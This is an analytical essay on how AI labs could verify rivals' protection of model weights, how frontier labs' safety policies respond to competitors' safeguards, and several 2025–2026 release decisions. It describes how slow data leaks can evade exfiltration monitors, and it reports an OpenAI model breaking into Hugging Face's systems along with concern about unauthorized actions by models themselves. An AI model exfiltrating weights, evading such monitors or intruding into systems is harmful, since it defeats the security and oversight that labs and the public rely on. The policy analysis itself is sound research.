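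If a lab tells a rival "we limit outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day," the rival has a lot to verify before it can judge how well the limit protects the weights. It needs to know the size of the weights and of any smaller version of the model that is nearly as good. Someone has to trace every cable out of the building, because a backup line or maintenance connection without a limit would make the cap useless. The rival also needs to know who can raise the limit and whether anyone would notice if they did.

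The number of sites also matters. If ten data centers each have a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief with access to all of them can take a different tenth of the file from each. Without output checks, stealing the whole compressed file would then take 15 hours instead of six days.

Labs also have legitimate reasons to move whole copies of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted drives for any transfer that exceeds the cap, so a rival would need to find out who handles the drives and who holds the keys.

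The output checks can also miss slow leaks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a method that raises an alarm as suspicious answers accumulate, and some very slow leaks escaped it for at least 250 answers. Such leaks are probably too slow to extract the weights, but they could reveal a small secret such as a decryption key, which would be enough for a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

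Even so, a cap on outgoing data may be the best thing for two labs to verify first. An inspector can test the cap by trying to exceed it, without seeing the weights or learning how the lab trained them. The labs could also agree on the device that enforces it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss monitoring devices that rival states would vet together and attach to each other's AI chips, though they note that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious testing. A device that only limits outgoing data should be simpler to build and check.

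### Copies that nobody has declared

Every method so far examines only places the lab has disclosed, but copies of the weights could be elsewhere. An engineer may have left one on a research server two years ago, a partner may have kept one after a contract ended, or a foreign intelligence service may already have one.

No test of the original file can rule out that someone has copied it, because copying doesn't change the file. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) says that "a perfect copy leaves no evidence". A lab also can't prove that it has deleted its spare copies. It can wipe a disk in front of an inspector, but *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that with ordinary data, nobody can prove that there is no secret backup.

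Quantum physics offers a partial exception, because quantum states generally can't be copied. Goyal and Raizes designed a test that lets a company with a quantum computer prove repeatedly that nobody has stolen a usable copy of a customer's encrypted data. This wouldn't help an AI lab, because running a model on today's chips requires decrypting the weights into ordinary memory, where somebody could copy them without leaving a trace.

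Baker and colleagues study a similar problem with international agreements. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. To find undeclared uses, they can look for hidden data centers, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months and uses a great deal of electricity. Weights are much easier to hide, since a one-terabyte file fits on a finger-sized drive and uses no power until someone runs the model.

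Undeclared copies of the weights could easily account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose inspections and attestation have reduced the chance of theft from all declared sites to 1 percent a year. If there is a 10 percent chance that a forgotten copy exists, and a 20 percent chance that a thief would find and take it that year, the forgotten copy adds 2 percentage points. Two thirds of the total risk would then come from a copy the rival didn't know about, even though it had verified everything it was shown.

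Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which could help here. Neither needs new technology, and an employee may remember the old research server. But interviews and whistleblowers are much less likely to reveal a copy that a foreign spy made.

A more promising approach is to make stray copies useless. If a lab encrypts the weights as soon as training produces them, and releases the key only to machines that pass attestation, nobody can read a forgotten or stolen copy without the key. The rival then has to believe that the key has only ever gone to machines on a list, which an inspector can check against a log, rather than that no other copies exist. The log could still be incomplete, and an insider or a hardware flaw could still expose the key. The lab also has to set this up before it trains the model, because the log can't show who copied the weights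 while they were readable on an ordinary server.

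## What do labs' policies say they will do about rivals' protections?

A lab can verify very little about how its rivals protect their weights, yet several labs' policies depend on how good those protections are. Some of these policies allow a lab to weaken its own safeguards if a rival's are worse. Anthropic's current policy also commits it to improving its safeguards, or delaying a model, if its rivals' are better. Since labs are rarely certain about each other's safeguards, the effect of each policy depends largely on how much proof it requires.

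### Anthropic's position from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) measured a model's danger against a baseline that could change if defenses improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies had released language models. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and explained that if other models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under this rule, a theft of OpenAI's weights would not have lowered the safeguards that Claude needed.

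Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception for extreme emergencies. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A competitor with careless security would have fallen far short of this test.

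By October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, but a footnote now allowed weaker safeguards in response to rivals. The May 2025 wording covered the case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little to the total risk. The Required Safeguards included the ASL-3 standard for weight security, so a rival's poor protection of its weights could have counted as a lack of equivalent safeguards.

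In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote was attached to the rule for changing the policy, so the Board of Directors would presumably have had to approve. But Anthropic didn't specify how sure it had to be about the rival or promise to stay safer than the rival. In 13 months, it went from refusing to count competitors' models to treating them as a possible reason to do less.

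### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place alone at a reasonable cost, but that the measures for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Its example was weight security at RAND's SL5, which RAND expects to require help from the national security community.

Anthropic also described a problem with its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that they are low-risk, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic therefore applied the stronger safeguards to its own models, but the ambiguous results were much less useful for persuading other companies or a government that had become more interested in competitiveness.

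The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the old footnote because Anthropic hasn't promised to adopt the most demanding safeguards alone, so it has no such promise to relax.

GovAI notes that some of Anthropic's promises don't depend on rivals, including at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological weapons thresholds. In that respect version 3 of its policy is firmer than the 2025 policy, which Anthropic could have relaxed in response to a careless rival. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's unconditional plan is much weaker than its recommendation for the industry. It recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4, but its own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, without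 promising that they will succeed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added Appendix A, which contains commitments related to competitors. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it might pause even when none of those commitments applied. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

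### What counts as "highly capable"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) applies two of the three commitments in Appendix A only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

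Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve at twice the normal rate. If training normally becomes nine times more effective each year, doubling that rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in one year. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

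Anthropic may already have reached this point. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock market filing in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, but they make Appendix A hard to apply, because it covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop", and the filing doesn't identify the future models or indicate when they will arrive.

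Anthropic would have even more trouble deciding whether a competitor's model is highly capable. METR had extensive private data when it judged that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of double, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic has no such data about Google or OpenAI, so it would be guessing at their capabilities as well as their safeguards.

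### Appendix A of Anthropic's policy

The table gives the evidence and action for each situation in Appendix A.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
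| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell; delay as needed |
| One competitor has a better measure | Strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

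If Anthropic is in the lead, it needs evidence about rivals' progress, and their weight security hardly matters. It could, however, face severe demands on its own security. For highly capable models, the industry recommendations call for a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. The argument must also cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop either group today, so it would probably have to hold back its best models until its security improved a great deal or a rival caught up.

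Anthropic can end this delay more easily than it can begin it. The commitment begins when there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rumor about a rival's unreleased model could change that belief. If a competitor stole Anthropic's weights, Anthropic would also lose its lead, so its poor security would release it from a promise to improve that security.

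The commitment to match careful competitors depends on good evidence about all of them. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and is 80 percent confident that each one can contain catastrophic risk. If those judgments are independent, the chance that all four can is 0.80⁴, or about 41 percent. Even at 95 percent confidence in each, the chance is only about 81 percent. One secretive company could stop the commitment from applying, even if the others protected their weights well and proved it.

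Even if the commitment did apply, Anthropic would only have to match its rivals' "overall risk reduction posture", not each rival's weight security. It could therefore argue that better defenses against jailbreaks made up for weaker protection against theft. That might be reasonable if the main danger came from ordinary users, but not if it came from a foreign intelligence service.

The commitment to copy a better measure from a single competitor is the most likely to affect weight security soon, because it doesn't require a highly capable model or information about every company. If Google proved that hardware in all its data centers strictly limited outgoing data, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it, provided it could do so as cheaply. But Anthropic runs its models on several companies' clouds and might reasonably argue that the same control would cost it more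 than it cost Google. Even when the commitment clearly applies, Anthropic can release its next model before it has caught up.

In December 2026 several companies are developing comparable models, and nobody outside knows how well most of them guard their weights. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are safe, so neither of its commitments to delay applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its judgment. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which it could do without invoking Appendix A.

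### When Anthropic argues that its own share of the risk is small

Anthropic's policy also covers the opposite case, where the company wants to go ahead even though AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. If it justifies this partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models, its Risk Report must explain the argument. Anthropic must say what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

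Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body of outsiders that can appoint some of the company's directors. If the argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

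This approval is a real check, because people who don't run the company could refuse it. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role or only a part, and the policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each model, so it isn't clear that the approval would always come before a release.

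The policy sets no standard of proof for Anthropic's argument that its own contribution to risk is small compared with its competitors'. Anthropic only has to report "what we know", whereas it needs "strong evidence" that its rivals are careful before it has to match them. In principle, a guess that a rival's weights are badly guarded could support a decision to proceed, as long as the report disclosed the reasoning and the Board and Trust accepted it. Anthropic does promise to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited, so readers could at least see that the company was relying on its rivals' failings.

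### Developers that no longer fear each other

Anthropic's recommendations would also let developers lower their defenses against each other if they were all under a credible safety regime, because they "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Each would still protect its weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime.

The reasoning is that the regime would also apply to stolen models, so a lab that stole one would still have to handle it safely. This would resolve much of Habryka's dispute with Anthropic over whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take Claude's weights from their own data centers. If the regime covered all of them, a theft would still harm Anthropic's business, but it would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

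But the regime would have to be good enough to find undeclared copies and deal with employees who stole weights without their company's approval. The rule is one of the recommendations for the whole industry, so it doesn't permit Anthropic to relax its defenses against competitors now.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's clause on competitors permits it to relax its safeguards but never requires it to improve them. In April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

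1. It must first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework itself adds that OpenAI will share information to support its claim to be more protective.

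OpenAI counts security controls among its safeguards, so a rival's poor protection of its model weights could be relevant. But it would be hard to meet the first condition by showing only that a rival's security is weak, because a badly guarded model that nobody has stolen hasn't yet given anyone a new capability. A confirmed theft would be much better evidence, and weights that anyone could download would be better still.

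The fourth condition requires another comparison, because OpenAI would have to know roughly how good a rival's weight security was to keep its own better. It could be sure of meeting the condition by keeping its own standards very high, but then it would have little reason to use the clause.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, appeared to approach a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached that level and still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework. The four conditions are therefore the latest known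 version of the clause, but the rewrite may change or remove them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind reserves more freedom than OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argued that some safeguards are worth much less to society if only one developer adopts them, and would reduce the risk effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

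This applies naturally to weight security. If Google reached SL4 while a rival kept an equally capable model at SL2, a thief would probably target the rival's. But Google didn't say how many organizations would have to fall short, by how much, or how it would find out. It also didn't promise to announce that it was doing less, or to stay more secure than the weakest developer.

The February 2025 frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for rivals less directly, by comparing a model with what people could already get. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Microsoft considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asked whether a model offered a material improvement over publicly available research and tools.

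If a competitor published its weights, all three companies could therefore conclude that their own models added less danger. Weak security around a private model wouldn't support that conclusion, because the model isn't available to the public. Even a theft might not support it for Microsoft or Amazon if a foreign government kept the stolen copy to itself.

### How poor evidence affects each policy

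The policies differ as much in how certain a lab must be as in what it may do.

| Policy | What rivals' protections could lead the lab to do | Standard of proof about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its required safeguards | None stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, Appendix A | Improve its safeguards or delay a model | "Clear" or "strong" evidence |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, marginal-risk argument | Proceed although industry-wide risk is high | None stated; disclosure, and approval by the Board and Trust if the argument is a major factor |
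| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Rigorous confirmation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt some of its own protocols | None stated |

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each study a third lab and conclude that its weights are 60 percent likely to be badly guarded. OpenAI couldn't relax its own safeguards, because 60 percent falls far short of the rigorous confirmation its policy requires. Anthropic wouldn't have to match the third lab's safeguards either, because a 40 percent chance that the lab is careful isn't the strong evidence its policy requires.

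OpenAI's rule therefore requires caution when evidence is poor, while Anthropic's is permissive. Labs can verify little about each other today, so Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' weight security is unlikely to apply for some time. Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to look for the evidence that would trigger that commitment.

Anthropic has good reason to demand strong evidence, because if a competitor's word were enough, the competitor could delay Claude by exaggerating its own security. But Anthropic could have reduced this danger in other ways, such as by committing to match any protection an independent auditor had confirmed, even if it knew nothing about the other labs.

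Better verification would affect Anthropic and OpenAI differently. If inspectors proved that every leading rival guarded its weights well, Anthropic would come much closer to having to match them. If they proved that one rival's weights were badly guarded and had been stolen, OpenAI might be allowed to lower its standards. A lab that admits its weaknesses could therefore help a competitor justify weaker protection. For example, OpenAI could cite Anthropic's public admission that it can't stop states that target it, though OpenAI would still have to show that its own protection was better.

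### The argument for these clauses, and the critics

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind defend their clauses with versions of the same argument, that the public is exposed to the risk from all AI models together, so one company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic fears that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

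Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a safety-minded company can lead others to improve their safety practices. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He supports slowing down but considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

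The argument is weaker for weight security than for pausing. A company that stops training models gives up revenue and may lose its lead, but one that stops criminals from stealing its best model protects its own investment, even if every rival is careless. Stronger security still costs money and slows researchers down, and the highest levels may be beyond any company acting alone.

Critics fear that such clauses make it easier for every company to do less. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. When Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised alarm. Anthropic made perhaps the best case against these clauses in 2023, when it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

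The extent of this danger depends on each policy's wording. Under Anthropic's 2025 footnote, two labs could each have repeatedly cited the other's weak safeguards to justify lowering their own. OpenAI's fourth condition makes this harder, because two labs can't both be more protective than each other. But one very careless company could still lead the rest to weaken their protections. If it protected its weights only against amateurs, every other lab could in principle move down to just above that level, provided it judged that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase.

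That judgment depends on whether a rival's weak security makes another lab's release less harmful, and none of these policies explains how to calculate that. Google DeepMind didn't even promise to make the judgment before doing less. Anthropic's Board and Trust would have to make it with whatever Anthropic knew about its competitors at the time.

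## Have rivals' protections changed any release decision so far?

No published release decision is based on how well a rival protects its model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained several major decisions since May 2025, mainly citing their own models' abilities and the state of their own safeguards. A rival's security may still have influenced those decisions privately.

These explanations do mention competitors, but usually for reasons other than their weight security. Suppose OpenAI releases a model that is good at hacking. If it does so because Google is about to release one just as good, it is responding to Google's capabilities. If it does so because Google lets any customer use such a model for hacking, it is responding to Google's limits on users. It is responding to Google's weight security only if it thinks someone has stolen Google's model or soon could. A company that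 says "attackers will have this soon anyway" could mean any of these.

| Date | Decision | Main published reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards | It couldn't rule out that the model needed them |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | The model's skill at attacking software |
| By mid-July 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | Its safeguards against misuse were ready |
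| August 2026 | Anthropic keeps "Model 2" for internal use | It never meant to release this experimental version |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and delays Astra | Astra's hacking ability and gaps in OpenAI's own controls |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards when it released the model. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to weapons of mass destruction, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to give its next top model the stronger safeguards even if the need was still uncertain, because it wanted to have them ready early and learn from running them. It said it might go back to the weaker safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was safe enough.

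That explanation compares Claude only with earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic's policy at the time would have let the company cite a careless competitor as a reason to lower its own safeguards, but Anthropic raised them instead.

A rival's weight security would probably have mattered little to this decision anyway. In its policy's change log, Anthropic explains why it had just excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It feared attacks in which large numbers of people used an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should have worried more about jailbreaks of a competitor's model than about theft of the competitor's weights. This argument has a gap, because a thief who published stolen weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once. But it suggests that Anthropic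 considered limits on users more important than weight security, at least for this danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as available to certain customers but not to the general public. Partners use it in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks.

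According to hugobowne's *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking abilities, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction. The policy's clauses on competitors therefore didn't determine the decision. In a test of attacks on Firefox, Mythos Preview succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete a private simulated attack from start to finish.

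Rivals' security could still have mattered to the plan behind Glasswing, since the theft of a rival's model could have shortened the defenders' head start. But the jump in the Firefox test is enough to explain why Anthropic gave defenders access first, even if it had no view on rivals' security.

The public release came later, with a newer model. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic held the model back from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which remains available only by invitation through Glasswing, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block a wider range of requests.

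A thief would therefore get the same thing by stealing either Anthropic's invitation-only model or its public one. In choosing between them, Anthropic was deciding what users could do.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it did consider rivals who might copy the model by training their own on its output. During long tasks, a model writes short passages between its actions, and these are useful for training another model. Anthropic has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrase many of these passages before users see them. To test its defenses, Anthropic trained other models on Claude's output. With the defenses on, those models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust". They slow the growth of a rival's capabilities and don't depend on how the rival stores its weights.

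ai.rud.is also complains that Mythos 5 remains restricted while equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, "roam free". If the two models really are equal, the marginal risk of opening up Mythos 5 might be small, and Anthropic has kept it closed anyway. But the comparison is the blogger's opinion, and even if it is correct, it concerns a model that people can already use, so nobody needs to steal it.

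### Model 2

Anthropic gave Axios a brief reason for not releasing Model 2, the internal model in its August report. It said that it routinely trains "exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Its staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and other work.

The explanation is plausible, but it leaves open why a company would not sell a better model. thezvi reports that Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent of a set of past technical problems at Anthropic, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. But it was ahead by only about a month's normal progress on Anthropic's broader index of capabilities. thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be too specialized to sell or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may not want to help others catch up. These are guesses,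 and the last concerns what competitors could learn from Model 2, not how well they guard their own models.

thezvi thinks it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2 and objects that Anthropic guards it only at ASL-3. For this decision, Anthropic's own weight security is therefore a much more pressing question than anyone else's.

### Other developers in the August Risk Report

The August Risk Report is the best place to look for an argument based on competitors, because it explains why Anthropic thinks it should keep developing and releasing models. According to thezvi, the report assesses both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, given that other developers' models exist.

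Marginal risk probably didn't play a major role in Anthropic's conclusions. The policy's rules on marginal-risk arguments apply only when the company considers industry-wide risk high, and in August Anthropic rated the risk as low in all four areas it assessed: misaligned models, automated AI research, known biological and chemical weapons, and new ones. Those ratings are for Anthropic's models, so industry-wide risk could be higher. But Anthropic had little need to argue that its own risk was comparatively low, since it already considered that risk low in absolute terms.

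Anthropic's estimate for new biological weapons shows where a rival's security could have entered. By thezvi's account, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent. It gave each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and put the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. For one group, the top of each range gives

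0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade.

With ten such groups the total is about 1 in 50, which is the figure Anthropic treats as a high estimate. The bottom of each range gives 1 in 20,000 for ten groups, which matches the lowest estimate thezvi mentions. (The number of groups is an inference from these figures.)

If one of the groups had stolen a capable model from a rival, it would already have a higher chance of success, and a release by Anthropic might raise that chance by less. None of the three steps treats that possibility separately. thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, but that criticism doesn't depend on how well other labs guard their weights.

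The report directly compares labs' weight security only once, when it claims that no frontier developer can stop attackers outside the scope of ASL-3, and ai.rud.is reports no evidence for this claim. The claim could support an argument about marginal risk, since a foreign state that can steal every lab's weights doesn't need Anthropic's to get a powerful model. But in ai.rud.is' account, Anthropic uses the claim to describe the limits of its own defenses and doesn't connect it to any release.

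Anthropic also discusses how it speeds up its competitors. Others train models on Claude's output, use Claude to help build their own systems and pick up ideas from Anthropic's research, and its success attracts investment to the field. Anthropic weighs these harms against the benefits of being at the frontier, such as Project Glasswing, its support for safety laws and the example it sets, and concludes that continuing is worth the risk. thezvi finds some merit in this but says Anthropic can't be objective about it. The argument depends partly on rivals' general conduct, because a good example is worth more if others are less careful, but it doesn't require anyone to know how they store their weights.

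### OpenAI and Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the break-in. By August 18, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

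OpenAI's reasons concern what its own models might do and whether OpenAI would notice. Its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and it wanted to isolate those runs better from the internet and its other systems. OpenAI said the changes had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that the new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

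The large run resumed on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests of attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more people doing defensive work.

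OpenAI doesn't mention a rival's weight security in any of these three announcements, but its own weight security did affect how it developed a model. The new measures it listed on August 7 include better protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard. By September, OpenAI was describing two dangers that its safeguards had to address, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself, and it didn't list theft of the weights separately.

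OpenAI did consider other developers in one respect. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt an urgent need to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", Axios reported. That concern is about other developers' capabilities and would apply even if they all guarded their weights perfectly.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that it had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing at the Critical level. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic, by Axios' account, was not slowing its development broadly. This is some evidence that a lab can act on its own risks without waiting for its competitors. But the pause was short, and a six-month pause would have been a much harder test of OpenAI's willingness to fall behind.

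### Later releases, and reasons that stay private

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In their system card, Anthropic says they have the strongest hacking abilities of any model it has released, and compares them with its own Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic's stated aim for its November pause in general releases was to improve safety, which is too broad to show whether competitors influenced the decision.

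The companies' own rules would make some private reasons public, but not all. OpenAI must disclose any safeguard it relaxes because of a rival, and Anthropic must explain some arguments about marginal risk. Neither rule clearly covers a company that keeps all its safeguards and launches a few weeks sooner.

A company also has good reasons to keep quiet about a rival's poor security. A public accusation could lead to a lawsuit, and the Frontier Model Forum limits how members may use what they learn through its exchange.

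The well-documented cases are also a biased sample. Companies write at length when they hold a model back or add unusual safeguards, because customers and the public want to know why. The arguments for acting on a rival's weak security mostly favor releasing sooner, and a company that releases a model on schedule has less to explain. If a lab had moved up a launch because it heard privately about a theft at a competitor, the announcement would probably look like any other.

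## How much does a rival's weak security reduce the risk a release adds?

Protecting or withholding a dangerous model achieves less if attackers can steal an equally good one from another lab. In the strongest version of this argument, attackers will get one whatever this lab does, so money spent on security stops nobody, and withholding the model only denies it to honest users, including the people who fix software flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made a similar case about models that anyone can download. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

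How far a rival's weak security supports this argument depends on how likely a theft is.

### The simple case

Let *a* be the chance that someone steals the lab's weights in a given year, and *b* the chance that someone steals an equally capable model from a rival. If the lab's model didn't exist, attackers would get such a model with probability *b*. If it does exist, they go without only when both thefts fail. For independent thefts, the chance of that is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so attackers get at least one model with probability *a* + *b* − *ab*. Subtracting *b* leaves the lab's own contribution:

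*a* + *b* − *ab* − *b* = *a*(1 − *b*)

The lab adds to the danger only when thieves take its weights and fail to take the rival's. The table uses *a* = 5 percent. (These numbers, and those in the later calculations, are illustrative.)

| Chance that someone steals the rival's model (*b*) | Chance that attackers get at least one model | What the lab adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points |
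| 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.5 points |

A single rival's security has to be very bad to reduce the added risk much. Even a 40 percent chance of theft leaves the lab adding 60 percent of the risk it would add if it had no rivals. However, *b* covers every rival with an equal model. If four rivals each have a 12 percent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88⁴, or about 40 percent.

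A trained model can be stolen even if the lab never releases it, so a release adds risk only by increasing *a*. If general hosted access raises *a* from 2 to 5 percent, and *b* is 40 percent, the release adds 3 × 0.60 = 1.8 percentage points of risk, compared with the 3 points a lab would count if it ignored its rivals.

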